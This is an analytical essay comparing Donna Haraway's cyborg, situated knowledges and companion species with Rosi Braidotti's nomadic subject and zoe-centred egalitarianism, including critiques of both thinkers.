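# Rosi Braidotti and Donna Haraway on cyborgs, companion species and the posthuman

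## Haraway's cyborg and situated knowledges

Donna Haraway (born 1944) is an American theorist of science and technology. She studied zoology and philosophy at Colorado College and received a doctorate in biology from Yale in 1972, according to her profile in Oxford University Press' *Key thinker*. From 1980 she taught feminist theory at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Her most widely read essays are "A Cyborg Manifesto" (1985) and "Situated Knowledges" (1988). She later wrote about "companion species," her term for kinds of beings, such as dogs and people, that make one another what they are through a shared history.

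Rosi Braidotti (born 1954), for many years at Utrecht University, is a feminist philosopher in the tradition of Baruch Spinoza and Gilles Deleuze. She writes about the "nomadic subject," a self that keeps changing but remains embodied and accountable for where it stands. She has drawn on Haraway for decades and counts her as a posthumanist, a label Haraway rejects. Braidotti's article "Posthuman, All Too Human" responds to an interview with Haraway printed in the same 2006 issue of *Theory, Culture & Society*.

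Braidotti and Haraway both work in feminist technoscience, the feminist study of science and technology as one practice, inseparable from power, money and gender. A scholar in this field who studies a microchip counts its physics, the army that paid for the research and the women who assemble it as part of what the chip is. In 1985 Haraway used the phrase "the social relations of science and technology" to rule out technological determinism, the idea that machines by themselves determine how people live.

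### How the Manifesto arose

The Manifesto began as a five-page assignment. Haraway told Nicholas Gane in *When We Have Never Been Human, What Is to Be Done?* (2006) that shortly after Ronald Reagan's election, the West Coast collective behind the journal *Socialist Review* asked her, Barbara Ehrenreich and many others what socialist feminists now had to change. Haraway also represented the collective at a conference of New Left movements in Cavtat, Yugoslavia, which helped her think about information technology across national borders. The finished essay was much longer than five pages and appeared as "A Manifesto for Cyborgs." She had wanted to call it "Cyborg Manifesto," as a joke on Marx's *Communist Manifesto*, and the reprint, Haraway's *A Cyborg Manifesto* (2016), has that title.

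Haraway's training in biology mattered as much as the politics. As a graduate student she left developmental biology, partly because her cells kept dying, and joined the laboratory of the ecologist Evelyn Hutchinson. His group read Virginia Woolf and Simone Weil alongside Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver's mathematical theory of communication. Haraway came to think that the objects biologists study have histories. She told Gane that ecologists could study an "ecosystem" only after people had begun to manage resources, trace energy with the help of nuclear facilities and borrow from wartime cybernetics, the science of control through feedback. She meant that people had made the world into something scientists could know in that way, not that ecosystems are inventions.

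She saw her own career the same way. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States put public money into science education, which made a biology doctorate possible for what she called an Irish Catholic girl. A policy meant to produce loyal technocrats had also produced dissidents. Much of the Manifesto generalizes from that experience.

### The cyborg as a figuration

A cyborg, short for "cybernetic organism", is a hybrid of machine and organism. Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline used the term in an early essay on altering the human body for space travel. Haraway later made the cyborg a figure for people whose lives and bodies consist partly of machines and information systems. She used it both to describe late twentieth-century life and as a political image.

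Haraway calls an image like the cyborg or Braidotti's nomad a figuration. It describes a real social position and helps people think beyond it. Figures are "both imaginary and material," as Haraway puts it in *The Haraway Reader* (2004), and they tie people to particular histories. A figuration must therefore describe a position that actual people occupy. People can be real-life cyborgs without having implants, and Haraway's examples include the Southeast Asian village women who worked in Japanese and American electronics firms, whom the anthropologist Aihwa Ong had studied.

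### Three boundary breakdowns

The Manifesto's argument starts from three distinctions that Haraway believed had broken down in American scientific culture by the late twentieth century.

Haraway writes that language, tool use, social behavior and mental events no longer convincingly separate humans from animals. In her account, two centuries of evolutionary biology had worn down the line between them, and many people no longer felt they needed it. She reads the animal rights movement as a clear-sighted recognition of this connection. She asserts more than she demonstrates here, but the passage means that the cyborg in the rest of the essay concerns animals as well as machines.

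The boundary between organism and machine broke down through changes in both machines and biology. Older machines did not move, design or regulate themselves, so people could regard them as mere imitations of life. Cybernetic machines do some of these things. Meanwhile, biologists had begun to describe organisms as systems that process coded information, a description that also fits these machines.

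The boundary between the physical and the non-physical, which Haraway treats as a subset of the one between organism and machine, blurred with microelectronics. Chips are everywhere, though almost nobody sees them, and their smallness is a form of power, as in her example of the cruise missile. Signals also travel far more easily than workers do, which she calls "a matter of immense human pain in Detroit and Singapore." When she reread the essay for Gane, this discussion satisfied her least because it makes it easy for readers to think of the virtual as immaterial. She insisted that the virtual rests on mining, manufacturing and migrant labor.

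### The informatics of domination

If these boundaries no longer hold, a politics that defends nature against technology no longer has a basis. Haraway argues that power has also changed. Her two-column chart lists the "comfortable old hierarchical dominations" on the left and the "scary new networks" on the right. Reproduction becomes replication, hygiene becomes stress management and mind becomes artificial intelligence. In the last row, white capitalist patriarchy becomes the "informatics of domination," her name for the new system.

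Haraway argues that engineers and biologists both translate the world into a problem of coding. Because information is a quantity, people can compare, take apart, reassemble and exchange anything they can express as information. Whoever controls such a system manages rates of flow and the points where components meet, and need not care about the integrity of a body or a family. The great danger to this control is a breakdown in communication. The military's shorthand for this was C3I (command, control, communication and intelligence), an $84 billion item in the 1984 American defense budget.

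Haraway ties this rather abstract account to wages. She borrows Richard Gordon's term "homework economy" for a restructuring that gives many jobs, including men's, the features employers once reserved for women's work: insecurity, irregular hours and easy replacement. She argues that new communications technology makes this economy possible, but does not cause it, by letting firms coordinate workers scattered across the world. She feared a society split between a well-educated technical elite and a mass of people, disproportionately people of color, with insecure work or none.

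Haraway does not want to return to the left-hand column of her chart. She points out that what people lose in such a transition often includes virulent forms of oppression that look natural only in hindsight.

### Affinity in place of identity

Many feminists had held that women could oppose such a system, and much of the Manifesto explains why Haraway finds that answer inadequate. Socialist feminists had extended Marx's concept of labor to housework and motherhood, and so made labor the basis of women's unity. The radical feminist Catharine MacKinnon based that unity on men's sexual appropriation of women. Haraway objects that both treated a partial explanation as a total one and could add race only at the end. In a note she concedes that her account of MacKinnon is reductive.

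Haraway's alternative comes largely from Chela Sandoval's work on "women of color" as a political identity. No essential trait defines the group. Chicanas and Black women in the United States found that "women" in practice meant white women and "Black" meant Black men, and "women of color" named a coalition that its members had to build deliberately. Haraway calls the principle affinity, a relation "not by blood but by choice." She had seen it in the Livermore Action Group, an anti-nuclear organization that in her description held together witches, engineers, Christians and Leninists. Critics told her that affinity sounded like a series of rational choices, and she later agreed, in the conversation with Gane, that unconscious processes and solidarities also bind people.

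### A nightmare, and a recent one

Haraway calls cyborgs the "illegitimate offspring of militarism and patriarchal capitalism," and of state socialism too, but adds that illegitimate children are often unfaithful to their origins. She therefore argues that feminists should work from inside the cyborg's position, which they already occupy whether they like it or not. A cyborg world can be seen as the final imposition of a grid of control on the planet, or as one where people live without fear of their kinship with animals and machines. Haraway asks feminists to hold both views at once, because anyone who keeps to one will miss either the dangers or the possibilities.

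Many readers took the essay as a celebration of technology. In 2004 Haraway complained that they had mistaken it for the ramblings of a "blissed-out, technobunny, fembot," and she later told the critic Cary Wolfe that it grew out of "an act of rage," a remark that Ravindranathan quotes in *This thick and fibrous now*. She protested most fully in a 2006 interview, when Gane asked whether she worried that everything becomes alike if everything can become code. She said she absolutely did, and that people had read her passages on universal code as her program when they described a threat. She had been "inhabiting a nightmare descriptively," she said, and the cyborg "is not about having an implant, it is not about liking it."

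The complaint is fair about the informatics of domination, which she had called scary in the original text. It is less fair to readers of the whole essay, because Haraway also argued there for "pleasure in the confusion of boundaries," imagined a "postgender world" (a phrase that started its own dispute) and ended by saying that she would rather be a cyborg than a goddess.

She was equally firm that cyborgs are recent. She told Gane that she dislikes accounts that project them backward, so that the first person to pick up a stone tool already counts as one. Humans have always lived in partnership with other beings and things, but cyborgs depend on information as scientists and engineers came to define it, and one might date them from the late nineteenth century, the 1930s or the Second World War. Ten years later, in *Staying with the Manifesto* (2017), she repeated to Sarah Franklin that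 "cyborg" is not a synonym for "robot" and belongs to the history of Bell Telephone, wartime research and Cold War surveillance. In 1985 she had written that "we are all chimeras." By 2006 she was saying that people live as cyborgs but also in other ways, a more modest claim that is easier to defend.

### "Situated Knowledges"

The Manifesto left open why anyone should believe what scientists report if scientific objects have histories and were made with the help of armies and corporations. "Situated Knowledges" answers this question. It began as a commentary on the philosopher Sandra Harding's book *The Science Question in Feminism* at a meeting in 1987.

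Haraway writes in *Situated Knowledges* (1988) that feminists had swung between two positions. Some had adopted a strong social constructionism, which treats science as a form of persuasion and its facts as moves in a contest for power. Haraway had found this useful against hostile science but grew nervous about it, because it left feminists with no claims of their own about the world and gave them another excuse not to learn physics. Others held on to objectivity and looked for a better, feminist science. Haraway wanted both an account of how history shapes every knowledge claim, including her own, and "a no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts of a 'real' world."

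Haraway bases her solution on how vision works. Every eye, organic or mechanical, is an active system that picks up some things and misses others. She learned this partly on walks with her dogs, whose eyes register little color and whose brains devote a lot of space to smell. Western thinkers, however, have long treated sight as independent of the body, as if an ideal observer could see everything from no particular place. Haraway calls this the "god trick." Satellites, scanners and electron microscopes make it more tempting because they seem to show the whole universe.

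She then makes the same criticism of relativism. A relativist who holds all positions to be equally good also stands nowhere, and has no more reason than the god-like observer to examine any particular position. Her alternative is situated knowledge, a form of objectivity that comes from partial, embodied and accountable standpoints. She writes that "only partial perspective promises objective vision." When others know where a claim comes from, they can see what instruments and interests lie behind it, check it, and hold somebody responsible for it.

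### Who answers for a satellite image

Haraway mentions spy satellites, and color photographs of the outer planets that technicians had reassembled from digital signals. An invented case shows more clearly how such images are made. Suppose a forestry ministry publishes a satellite image with red patches around a village and announces that the villagers have cleared protected forest. A sensor measured reflected light in a few bands of the spectrum, on a day when the orbit and the clouds allowed it. Engineers had decided how much ground each pixel would cover, an analyst decided what signal would count as "cleared," and somebody chose red. These choices shaped the image, though it looks like a plain record. If the villagers rotate their fields and let old plots grow back, the analyst's threshold may have caused a resting field to be counted as illegal clearing.

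A ministry that presents the image as simply what is there performs the god trick, and no one in particular is accountable for the red patches. A relativist would reply that the ministry and the village each have their own story, but this also leaves the ministry unaccountable. On Haraway's account, the ministry has to disclose who set the threshold and why. Its staff also have to walk the plots with the people who farm them, and question the farmers' account too, since the farmers have a stake in the result. The revised map is still a view from somewhere, but it can distinguish fallow land from cleared land, which the first map could not.

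A note to the Manifesto gives a real example. In May 1987 women protested at the nuclear test site in Nevada under a photograph of the whole Earth from space, with the slogan "Love Your Mother." Although the photograph shows a planet without owners, the demonstrators applied for permits from the Western Shoshone, on whose territory the government had built the site in the 1950s. When the police arrested them for trespassing, they replied that the police were the trespassers. Haraway belonged to one of the groups that took part.

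### Can a partial view correct itself?

An obvious objection to situated knowledges is that people cannot see what their own position hides from them. If nobody may claim the view from nowhere, there is also no neutral position from which to compare two partial views and find the mistaken one.

Haraway grants the first half. No standpoint is innocent, she writes, including those of oppressed people. She prefers to start from their standpoints because people subject to power have a decent chance of noticing the god trick, but their accounts need critical examination like anyone else's. Even self-knowledge is indirect, since "we are not immediately present to ourselves." She answers the second half by arguing that knowers correct one another. A self that is never finished or whole can join with another and "see together without claiming to be another." On this view, rational knowledge is a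 continuing argument among people who interpret from different positions and keep track of the differences in power between them. She also holds that the things they study can resist their interpretations, and she asks scientists to expect surprises from them.

Her best evidence comes from primatology. Researchers in that field, many of them women, had come to see female primates as actively shaping the life of their groups, where earlier accounts had treated them as passive. Haraway leaves the new account open to contest and does not call it simply true. But it came from new observers who worked within the science, and neither a view from nowhere nor a refusal to judge would have produced it.

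This meets the objection only in part. It explains how people with one partial view can expose the faults of another, provided they get a hearing, which the ministry in the village case might refuse them. It gives no rule for settling a continuing disagreement between two careful, self-critical groups. Haraway says that we should seek out perspectives that promise knowledge for building "worlds less organized by axes of domination," but that is a political test, and a person with other politics could reject it. She does not claim to have solved this problem, and writes that no doctrine of representation or discovery "guarantees anything."

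## What Braidotti takes from the cyborg, and how her nomadic subject differs

Braidotti agrees with Haraway that thinkers have to say where they stand, but her own figuration is the nomad. *Nomadic Subjects* (Braidotti, 1994) presents the nomadic subject as a situated and culturally differentiated understanding of the self, particularly the feminist self. Class, race, ethnicity, gender and age shape a person all at once, so nobody is simply a woman or simply a worker. The nomad has a critical consciousness that resists settling into socially prescribed ways of thinking and behaving. Nomadic peoples inspired the image, but Braidotti remarks that some of the greatest trips take place at home, and her nomad need not travel.

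Twelve years later, in *Posthuman, All Too Human* (2006), Braidotti described the individual as a portion of forces, flows and passions, stable enough to keep changing without being destroyed. Such a self still needs something to hold it together, and the feminist scholar Maria Tamboukou points out in *Feeling the Real* (2021) that Braidotti's *Metamorphoses* (2002) describes a "glue," partly psychic and partly symbolic, that joins the fragments.

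Braidotti also draws on her own life, calling herself a migrant who turned nomad. She drafted an earlier book, *Patterns of Dissonance*, in French, then rewrote the English translation so heavily that it became, in her words, a translation without originals. She tells such stories to make herself accountable for the figure she uses.

The cyborg and the nomadic subject are both openly invented. Haraway calls the Manifesto an attempt at an "ironic political myth," and Braidotti calls the nomadic subject a myth or "political fiction." In 1994 Braidotti praised two earlier fictions of this kind. The cyborg's electronic circuits suggested new patterns of connection and affinity, and the French philosopher Luce Irigaray's image of two lips suggested closeness without closure. Braidotti drew on both for the nomad, because she wanted Haraway's connections without giving up Irigaray's attention to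 the female body.

The cyborg, however, describes a condition people are already in, "an obligatory worlding," as Haraway put it to Gane, while the nomadic subject describes a consciousness that a person has to cultivate. A woman who assembles microchips is a cyborg simply by doing that work, but on Braidotti's definition she becomes a nomad only when she resists the role that goes with it. Haraway uses the cyborg to show feminists where they can act inside a technological system, whereas Braidotti uses the nomadic subject to explain how people without a fixed identity can act at all, and how they can act together.

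### Location, power and labor

Braidotti designed the nomadic subject to meet the demand that women speak from their own bodies, countries and histories instead of speaking for women everywhere. The poet Adrienne Rich called this demand the "politics of location." Virginia Woolf had written that as a woman she had no country, and Tamboukou reports that Braidotti objected to celebrating the lack of a common anchoring point. In 2006 Braidotti wrote of "the politics of location, or situated knowledges," as if Rich's term and Haraway's meant the same thing. In that article, a location is a memory that people carry in their bodies, including whatever contradicts the dominant account of who they are. This idea rests on what Braidotti calls process ontology, the view that relations are more basic than the things they relate. Haraway says something close to this when she tells Gane that it is "relationalities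 all the way down."

Joining the two ideas extends Haraway's from claims about the world to whole lives, but it loses part of her aim, which was to make claims that other people can check. An analyst, for example, can be completely honest about her own location and still misread a satellite image.

Braidotti also adopts Haraway's account of power and uses it to criticize the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault. Foucault studied how institutions such as prisons train bodies to obey, and how states manage the life of whole populations, which he called biopower. His best-known example is the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching and so learn to police themselves. Braidotti (1996), in *Cyberfeminism with a Difference*, argues that this model no longer fits technology, which has become the far more complex apparatus that Haraway calls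 the informatics of domination.

Braidotti gives her reasons in the 2006 article. Foucault's analysis rests on an early twentieth-century system of production, and it neglects women. Haraway knows the new technology first-hand and describes a power that works through networks and redesigned communications. Unlike a prison warden, who wants every inmate to behave, a company that coordinates factories through a data network can drop a worker without reforming her. Braidotti quotes a footnote in which Haraway writes that Foucault "names a form of power at its moment of implosion."

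By the time that article appeared, Haraway's own judgment was milder. She told Gane that Foucault's biopower "remains necessary" but needs updating for a world in which genomes and databases also generate wealth, and she coined "technobiopower" for this update. This seems the better position, because prisons and public health offices still manage populations alongside the networks, and often through them. Haraway expects her own figures to become dated as well. In 1999 she told Markussen, Olesen and Lykke (*Cyborgs, Coyotes and Dogs*, 2000) that the cyborg has "a rather short half-life" as an oppositional figure and can become an alibi that makes comfortable people more comfortable.

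The third borrowing concerns labor. In *The Posthuman* (2013) Braidotti counts the underpaid digital workforce as cyborgs along with the fighter pilot. The Manifesto already included women in electronics factories, but Braidotti puts more emphasis on how different the lives of people called cyborgs can be. In her 1996 essay she names Dolly Parton, Elizabeth Taylor and Jane Fonda as "cyborg goddesses," rich white media stars with artificially reconstructed bodies, and contrasts them with the "cheap sweat and blood" of a disposable workforce in the Third World. She concludes that the new media world intensifies class relations, and she repeats the passage almost word for word in 2006, without the film stars. A category broad enough to cover both a pilot and a factory worker remains useful only if the person applying it also asks who controls the machine and who is paid badly to build it.

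### Sexual difference in a "post-gender" world

The Manifesto calls the cyborg a creature of a "post-gender world," a phrase Haraway came to regret. In 1999 she told Markussen and colleagues that she had never liked it. When they reminded her that she had used it, she replied that she had no idea it would become an "ism." She objected to the utopian reading, in which it no longer matters whether someone is a man or a woman. She describes gender as an obligatory and unequal distribution of property, sexuality and reproductive rights, and she accepts "post-gender" only if it means that this arrangement is not necessary. She insisted that her cyborg was female, because she was taking over a figure that soldiers and male science fiction writers had largely defined. In 2006 she told Gane that the world is post-gender in some ways and "ferociously gender-in-place" in others.

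For Braidotti, sexual difference means a basic asymmetry between the positions of men and women, in language and culture as well as in law or pay. The 1996 essay starts from Simone de Beauvoir's view that Western culture lets men stand for humanity in general, so that they lose touch with their bodies, while it confines women to their bodies, so that they lose their standing as subjects. Women therefore need to loosen their tie to the body, while men need to recover theirs. This is why Braidotti distrusts the dream of leaving the body behind in cyberspace, which she thinks presents an old masculine ideal as everybody's future.

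Her example is the film *The Lawnmower Man*, in which a scientist uses virtual reality to expand the mind of a man with an intellectual disability. The man becomes godlike, but when he shares the experience with his girlfriend, she loses her mind. Braidotti also expected the gap between men and women in computer use, programming and design to grow just when the technology was supposed to bring about a world beyond gender. One film cannot prove that forecast, but it does show that people can use new machines to pursue old fantasies, which is the more important part of her argument.

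Braidotti later called advanced capitalism "post-gender." In *Affirming the Affirmative* she writes that it is dominated by a "trans-sexual social imaginary," a stock of images in which machines blur sexual identities. She rejects the view that such machines by themselves create a space where everything is allowed. A company can use androgynous images in its advertisements and still pay women less. Since the blurring of gender is then a feature of the market, feminists cannot take it as a sign that they have won.

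Haraway's later remarks are compatible with nearly all of this, but she and Braidotti differ over the priority of sexual difference. In *Nomadic Subjects*, a feminist who speaks as a woman recognizes class, race and age but gives priority to sexual difference. Braidotti's *Metamorphoses* opens with a chapter called "Becoming Woman, or Sexual Difference Revisited." Her later article, *A Critical Cartography of Feminist Post-postmodernism*, makes this ranking less obvious by placing the sexualized bodies of women beside racialized people and the "naturalised" bodies of animals as the others of humanism's unitary subject. Haraway, by contrast, credits feminists of color with refusing to analyze gender on its own.

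The woman in the chip factory is a hard case for Braidotti. Her employer wants her because she is a woman, comes from a poor country and will work for little, and it is difficult to see why one of these facts should come first. Haraway's principle suits her situation better, but Braidotti's suits the film better, because a list of social categories would not explain why the same machine exalts the man and destroys the woman.

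### How far to trust Freud

Sigmund Freud held that children become men and women through the Oedipus complex, in which they desire one parent and see the other as a rival. Many feminists took this as a description of how male authority gets into people's minds. Others thought the theory helped keep that authority in place.

In the 2006 article, Braidotti agrees with Haraway that the psychoanalytic picture of the unconscious is conservative, bound to the family and heterosexist. But she thinks it accurately describes a culture with those features, and she will not blame psychoanalysis "for bringing the bad news." She disagrees with psychoanalysts when they argue that the order they describe is necessary and cannot change. She reads Haraway as coming close to resisting psychoanalysis altogether.

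Haraway said roughly the same of herself. In the 1999 conversation with Markussen and colleagues, she called the cyborg "specifically anti-psychoanalytic." She thought Freudian tools had produced marvelous work in feminist film theory but did not seem right for analyzing science and technology. She said the cyborg does have an unconscious, but not Freud's, and that its dreams do not go back to a garden of Eden.

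By 2006 Haraway had moved closer to Braidotti on psychoanalysis. She told Gane that Freud's theory was "only a neighbourhood analysis, although rather a powerful one," which presumably means that it holds for some people in some places. She also said that critics need psychoanalytic mechanisms, with a reworked notion of the unconscious, to explain why people go on believing that the virtual is immaterial. She suggested that they believe it because they have invested in the fantasy.

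Both women think that people have an unconscious and that history can change it. They disagree about how much of it Freud described, and this affects their politics. If he described the dominant culture as a whole, feminists cannot simply adopt a better image. In her 1996 essay, Braidotti argues that they have to assimilate and mourn the old figure of Woman before anything new can take hold, and she borrows Freud's story of the totemic meal, in which the living consume the dead, to make the point. In the meantime, women can act "as if" Woman were still their location, and treat femininity as a set of costumes they know well and need not wear. If Freud described only part of that culture, other stories are already available, and Haraway can start telling them. Neither offers evidence that would settle how much he described.

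### Are the figures metaphors?

Braidotti's reading of Haraway is most open to challenge in the dispute about language. In *Posthuman, All Too Human* she finds a deep alliance between companion species and her nomadic subject, which she describes as materialist, "therefore not textual," and as "neo-literal," meaning "resolutely not metaphorical." She says Haraway's use of the cyborg depends on rejecting a semiotic method, which studies things as signs. She also sees little in common between Haraway and Jacques Derrida, the philosopher of deconstruction, whom she associates with a celebration of undecidability.

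Haraway contradicts much of this in the same issue of the journal. "All language is tropic, including mathematical language," she tells Gane. A trope is a turn of speech, and for Haraway also a place where people trip and so arrive somewhere new. She calls bodies and other objects of knowledge "material-semiotic" because matter and meaning together make them. She calls the belief that signs are immaterial the "tyranny of clarity." Seven years earlier she had told Markussen and colleagues that the cyborg is always both literal and figurative, and that this "undecidability" was what interested her about technoscience. Braidotti had used the word "undecidability" to distinguish Haraway from Derrida.

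Haraway's OncoMouse needs to be read both literally and as a metaphor. OncoMouse is a laboratory mouse that scientists engineered for cancer research, and it was the first animal to be patented. Haraway calls her a sister and presents her as a Christ-like figure who suffers so that women with breast cancer may live. A purely metaphorical reading leaves out the real mouse with a tumor, but the story of sacrifice also matters because it leads people to ask who benefits and whether the suffering is justified.

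Braidotti is right that Haraway's figures do not merely stand for something else, as a lion on a flag stands for courage, and that their purpose is political. But she is wrong to infer that they are not textual or semiotic, since Haraway holds that texts and signs are themselves material. The inference also does not fit Braidotti's own earlier work. In 1994 she called nomadic shifts a "performative metaphor" and defended myth-making as a way out of political stasis. That view of figurations was closer to Haraway's than Braidotti's 2006 article suggests.

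### Who gets to be a nomad?

Tamboukou, who had long used the nomadic subject in her research, came to doubt it after she interviewed migrant and refugee women in Greece. Braidotti had written that the feminist nomad has no passport, or too many. Hanna, who had left Sierra Leone, did not know that travelers needed one until a consul told her. Nadia, a young Afghan, said, "Without identity, you don't have any right, you are nothing." She had lost her mother and sister while trying to cross from Turkey into Greece, and had worked for three years in slave-like conditions in Istanbul's garment industry. She saved for her passage and crossed in a container with forty people.

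These women wanted the fixed legal identity that the nomad is supposed not to be strongly attached to. Tamboukou concludes that the person behind the image of the nomad is mostly white, Western and privileged. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, she argues that using words is a way of acting as well as describing, so a theory that uses "nomad" as a term of praise can hurt people who were forced to wander. She proposes instead the "non-nomad," a figure that keeps the hope of free movement but starts from the restrictions on it. Birgitte Thorsen Vilslev (2024), in *Et kritisk posthumant subjekt?*, follows the exchange between Braidotti and Haraway up to Braidotti's *Posthuman Feminism* (2021) and asks, in light of Tamboukou's criticism, who has real access to nomadic freedom.

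Braidotti had answered earlier critics of the passport image. She wrote that having no passport is not equivalent to having too many, and that a figuration is meant to map the power relations that separate the two positions. She had also noted that goods and data circulate more freely than asylum seekers do. Her insistence on location supports this reply, because if all subjects must account for where they stand, a professor with two passports cannot present her own freedom as the general condition. Nomadic consciousness also allows people a stable base. Nadia could hold a residence permit and still refuse to let any single identity define her permanently.

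This answers the charge that Braidotti treats the refugee and the professor alike, but not Tamboukou's complaint that she recommends detailed maps of mobility and never really draws one, so that the privileged case remains the model. The criticism applies less to the cyborg, because Haraway uses that figure to describe something that happens to people. A refugee whom border officials register in a database is a cyborg whether or not she has any freedom. Becoming a nomadic subject, however, is an achievement, and Braidotti has yet to show in any detail what it would take for someone in Nadia's position to become one.

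## Companion species and zoe: two accounts of humans and other animals

Haraway's 1985 Manifesto began with the boundary between humans and animals, but most of it was about machines. She returned to animals in *The Companion Species Manifesto* (2003), a short book about dogs and their people, and developed the idea much further in *When Species Meet* (Haraway, 2008). Both Haraway and Braidotti deny that humans stand apart from other species. Haraway begins with one dog and asks how she and the dog came to share a playing field, while Braidotti, in *The Posthuman*, begins with life in general.

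### A woman, a dog and the gold rush

Cayenne, an Australian shepherd, is Haraway's partner in agility, a sport in which a dog runs a course of hurdles and tunnels with a human handler. Haraway notes that Cayenne has a microchip under her skin and a pedigree that covers twenty generations, while she herself has a driver's license and does not know her great-grandparents' names. People call the dog "purebred" and the woman "white," although both have very mixed ancestry. They play on land that settlers took from Native Americans, where Cayenne's ancestors herded sheep brought from Australia to feed the miners of the California gold rush.

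Haraway calls this mixture "naturecultures", a single word because she considers nature and culture inseparable. Her dog Cayenne's quickness is a biological trait, but breeders valued it because ranchers needed it, and the ranches depended on conquest and gold.

This shared history makes woman and dog companion species. Haraway traces "companion" to the Latin for "with bread," so companions are those who eat together. She traces "species" to a verb meaning "to look," which she connects to respect, or looking back. The term extends beyond pets to the bacteria a human body needs, and she leaves room for technologies and landscapes. She writes that "the partners do not precede their relating." By this she means that woman and dog were changed by their meeting, though each brought a long inheritance to it.

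Haraway sees this happen in training. She told Gane that she and Cayenne learn to focus on each other and to do something new to both that neither can do alone. When a run goes badly, other competitors say the pair look as if they have never met and the handler should introduce herself to her dog. The relationship is unequal, because Haraway chose the sport and, as she admits, Cayenne lost the ability to have puppies by "surgery without consultation." But a handler who cannot read her dog will not get far round the course, so the human has to change too.

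Haraway's best evidence comes from the primatologist Barbara Smuts, who studied baboons in Kenya as a graduate student. Her teachers had advised her to behave like a rock so that the baboons would forget about her, but they kept staring at her and moving away. Smuts then copied how the baboons walked, sat and used their eyes. They began to give her dirty looks when she came too close, and she moved off in response. After that, both sides could relax and she could collect her data. This shows that ignoring an animal is not neutral behavior, and that a scientist can learn more by responding. It gives weaker support to the idea that both partners change. Smuts wrote that the baboons "remained themselves." Haraway thinks that they must have changed too, but she cites no observation of such a change.

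Haraway calls cyborgs "junior siblings" in the larger family of companion species because they are so recent. Cayenne belongs to both groups, since she carries a microchip and has given DNA to two research projects. Haraway's change of emphasis was also political, since she wanted to work from a despised position. Her feminist friends had thought the cyborg all bad in 1980, but by 2006 it had become respectable. She told Gane that the despised figure was now an old lady with a small dog, whom she had found in the work of Deleuze and his co-author, the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari.

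### Braidotti's argument from zoe

Braidotti gives technical senses to two Greek words for life, *bios* and *zoe*. *Bios* is the portion of life that Western thinkers have traditionally reserved for humans. *Zoe* is the wider life of animals and other nonhuman beings, a generative force that runs through all species. Her "zoe-centred egalitarianism" is an ethics that values this shared life without ranking humans at the top.

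Braidotti starts from the claim that living matter organizes itself. A cell, for example, maintains its own membrane without outside direction. She combines this with Spinoza's monism, the doctrine that mind and body are not two separate substances. If all living things can organize themselves, this capacity does not set humans apart. Capitalism, she argues, already profits from it. Companies patent seeds and cells and collect genetic data, and they care little whether the valuable information comes from a person or a bacterium. She calls this an opportunistic way of giving up human supremacy, because companies drop the old hierarchy without accepting new obligations. She concludes that ethics should value relations across species for what bodies can do rather than for the profit in them.

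These premises don't establish the conclusion, since the bacterium that causes tuberculosis also organizes itself and nobody infers that doctors should leave it alone. The argument does remove one common reason for ranking humans first. Braidotti also overstates how far the market has made species equal. She writes that it makes all animals "equally disposable," but two pages earlier she jokes about diet clinics for pets in Los Angeles, a kind of care that pigs raised for slaughter don't receive.

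Braidotti says that humans and other species belong to a "nature–culture continuum," yet she calls humanity "the primary cause for the mess" in the environment and asks it to show other species some goodwill, which no one could ask of a wolf. Her ethics seems to need the difference between humans and animals that the continuum was meant to remove. She can reply that a continuum rules out only an absolute break. People may consist of the same matter as wolves and still have far more power, along with the ability to answer for how they use it. This is a good reply, but it bases responsibility on human power and much less on shared zoe.

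### Why not animal rights?

Many people who oppose human supremacy want to give animals rights. Braidotti calls their position a compensatory humanism, which extends to animals the standing that humanists once reserved for "Man," an ideal that in practice meant a white, male, able-bodied citizen. She objects that extending the human category to animals as a favor confirms the division between human and animal. She also argues that it erases what is distinctive about each animal, because it treats all of them as emblems of a universal value, empathy.

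Both objections apply reasonably well to the primatologist Frans de Waal, who finds empathy and the beginnings of morality in apes. They work poorly against Peter Singer, whom Braidotti describes as defending the "moral rationalism of animals." But Singer, a utilitarian, bases his case on the capacity to suffer, so a hen's pain in a cramped cage counts whether or not the hen can reason or resembles a person.

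Braidotti wants the middle ground between humans and animals to stay "normatively neutral," an open experiment with no moral conclusions set in advance. That leaves her with little to say to someone who keeps a hen in a cage, whereas a legal right would at least give a court grounds to close it. An entry on the website Critical Posthumanism helps explain this gap by distinguishing the equality that oppressed groups demand in order to change society from zoe-centred egalitarianism, which aims to produce a different kind of human subject. The hen benefits only if that new subject also behaves differently. Braidotti does say that people remain accountable for the well-being of the animals they manufacture, and Faria (2021), in *Feminism has more resources than most political cultures to address animal rights*, introduces her as an ally of the movement, though not an activist.

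Haraway is no closer to the animal rights position. She thinks people who ask only whether animals suffer end up seeing them only as victims, and she would rather ask whether they can play or work. She accepts some killing for food but wants animals slaughtered where they lived, a rule she expects would greatly reduce meat-eating. *After Species Meet*, a review in the journal *Humanimalia*, reports that her 2003 manifesto puzzled some readers because it seemed to offer little to animal liberation. Its reliance on working dogs also seemed to sentimentalize the subject, since few other animals have so close a bond with people.

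### The quarrel over Deleuze and Guattari

In *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980), Deleuze and Guattari describe "becoming-animal," a change in the self that breaks with fixed human identity and doesn't involve imitating or keeping an animal. They are arguing against Freud, who traced desire back to the family. Someone who becomes animal stops being a separate individual with a place in a family tree and joins something like a pack, which grows by contagion instead of descent. One of their examples is Captain Ahab's bond with the whale Moby Dick, which they contrast with an elderly woman's attachment to her little cat or dog. "Anyone who likes cats or dogs is a fool," they write. They see pets as the opposite of becoming-animal because owners turn them into members of the family.

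Haraway had hoped to find allies in Deleuze and Guattari, since she too emphasizes alliances over descent. Instead she found scorn for ordinary life and no curiosity about actual animals. She told Gane that their chapter on becoming-animal was "an insult," and in *When Species Meet* she calls it a display of misogyny and fear of aging. She also disputes the charge that pets draw people back into the family, citing trained dogs that help autistic children tolerate human touch and visiting dogs that can revive old people's interest in a bigger life.

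Haraway finds Jacques Derrida "much more helpful." In a lecture, Derrida described standing naked in the bathroom while his cat looked at him, and insisted that this was a real cat responding to him, not a symbol or a machine. Haraway gives him great credit for that, but complains that he then wrote about his own shame and never asked what the cat was interested in.

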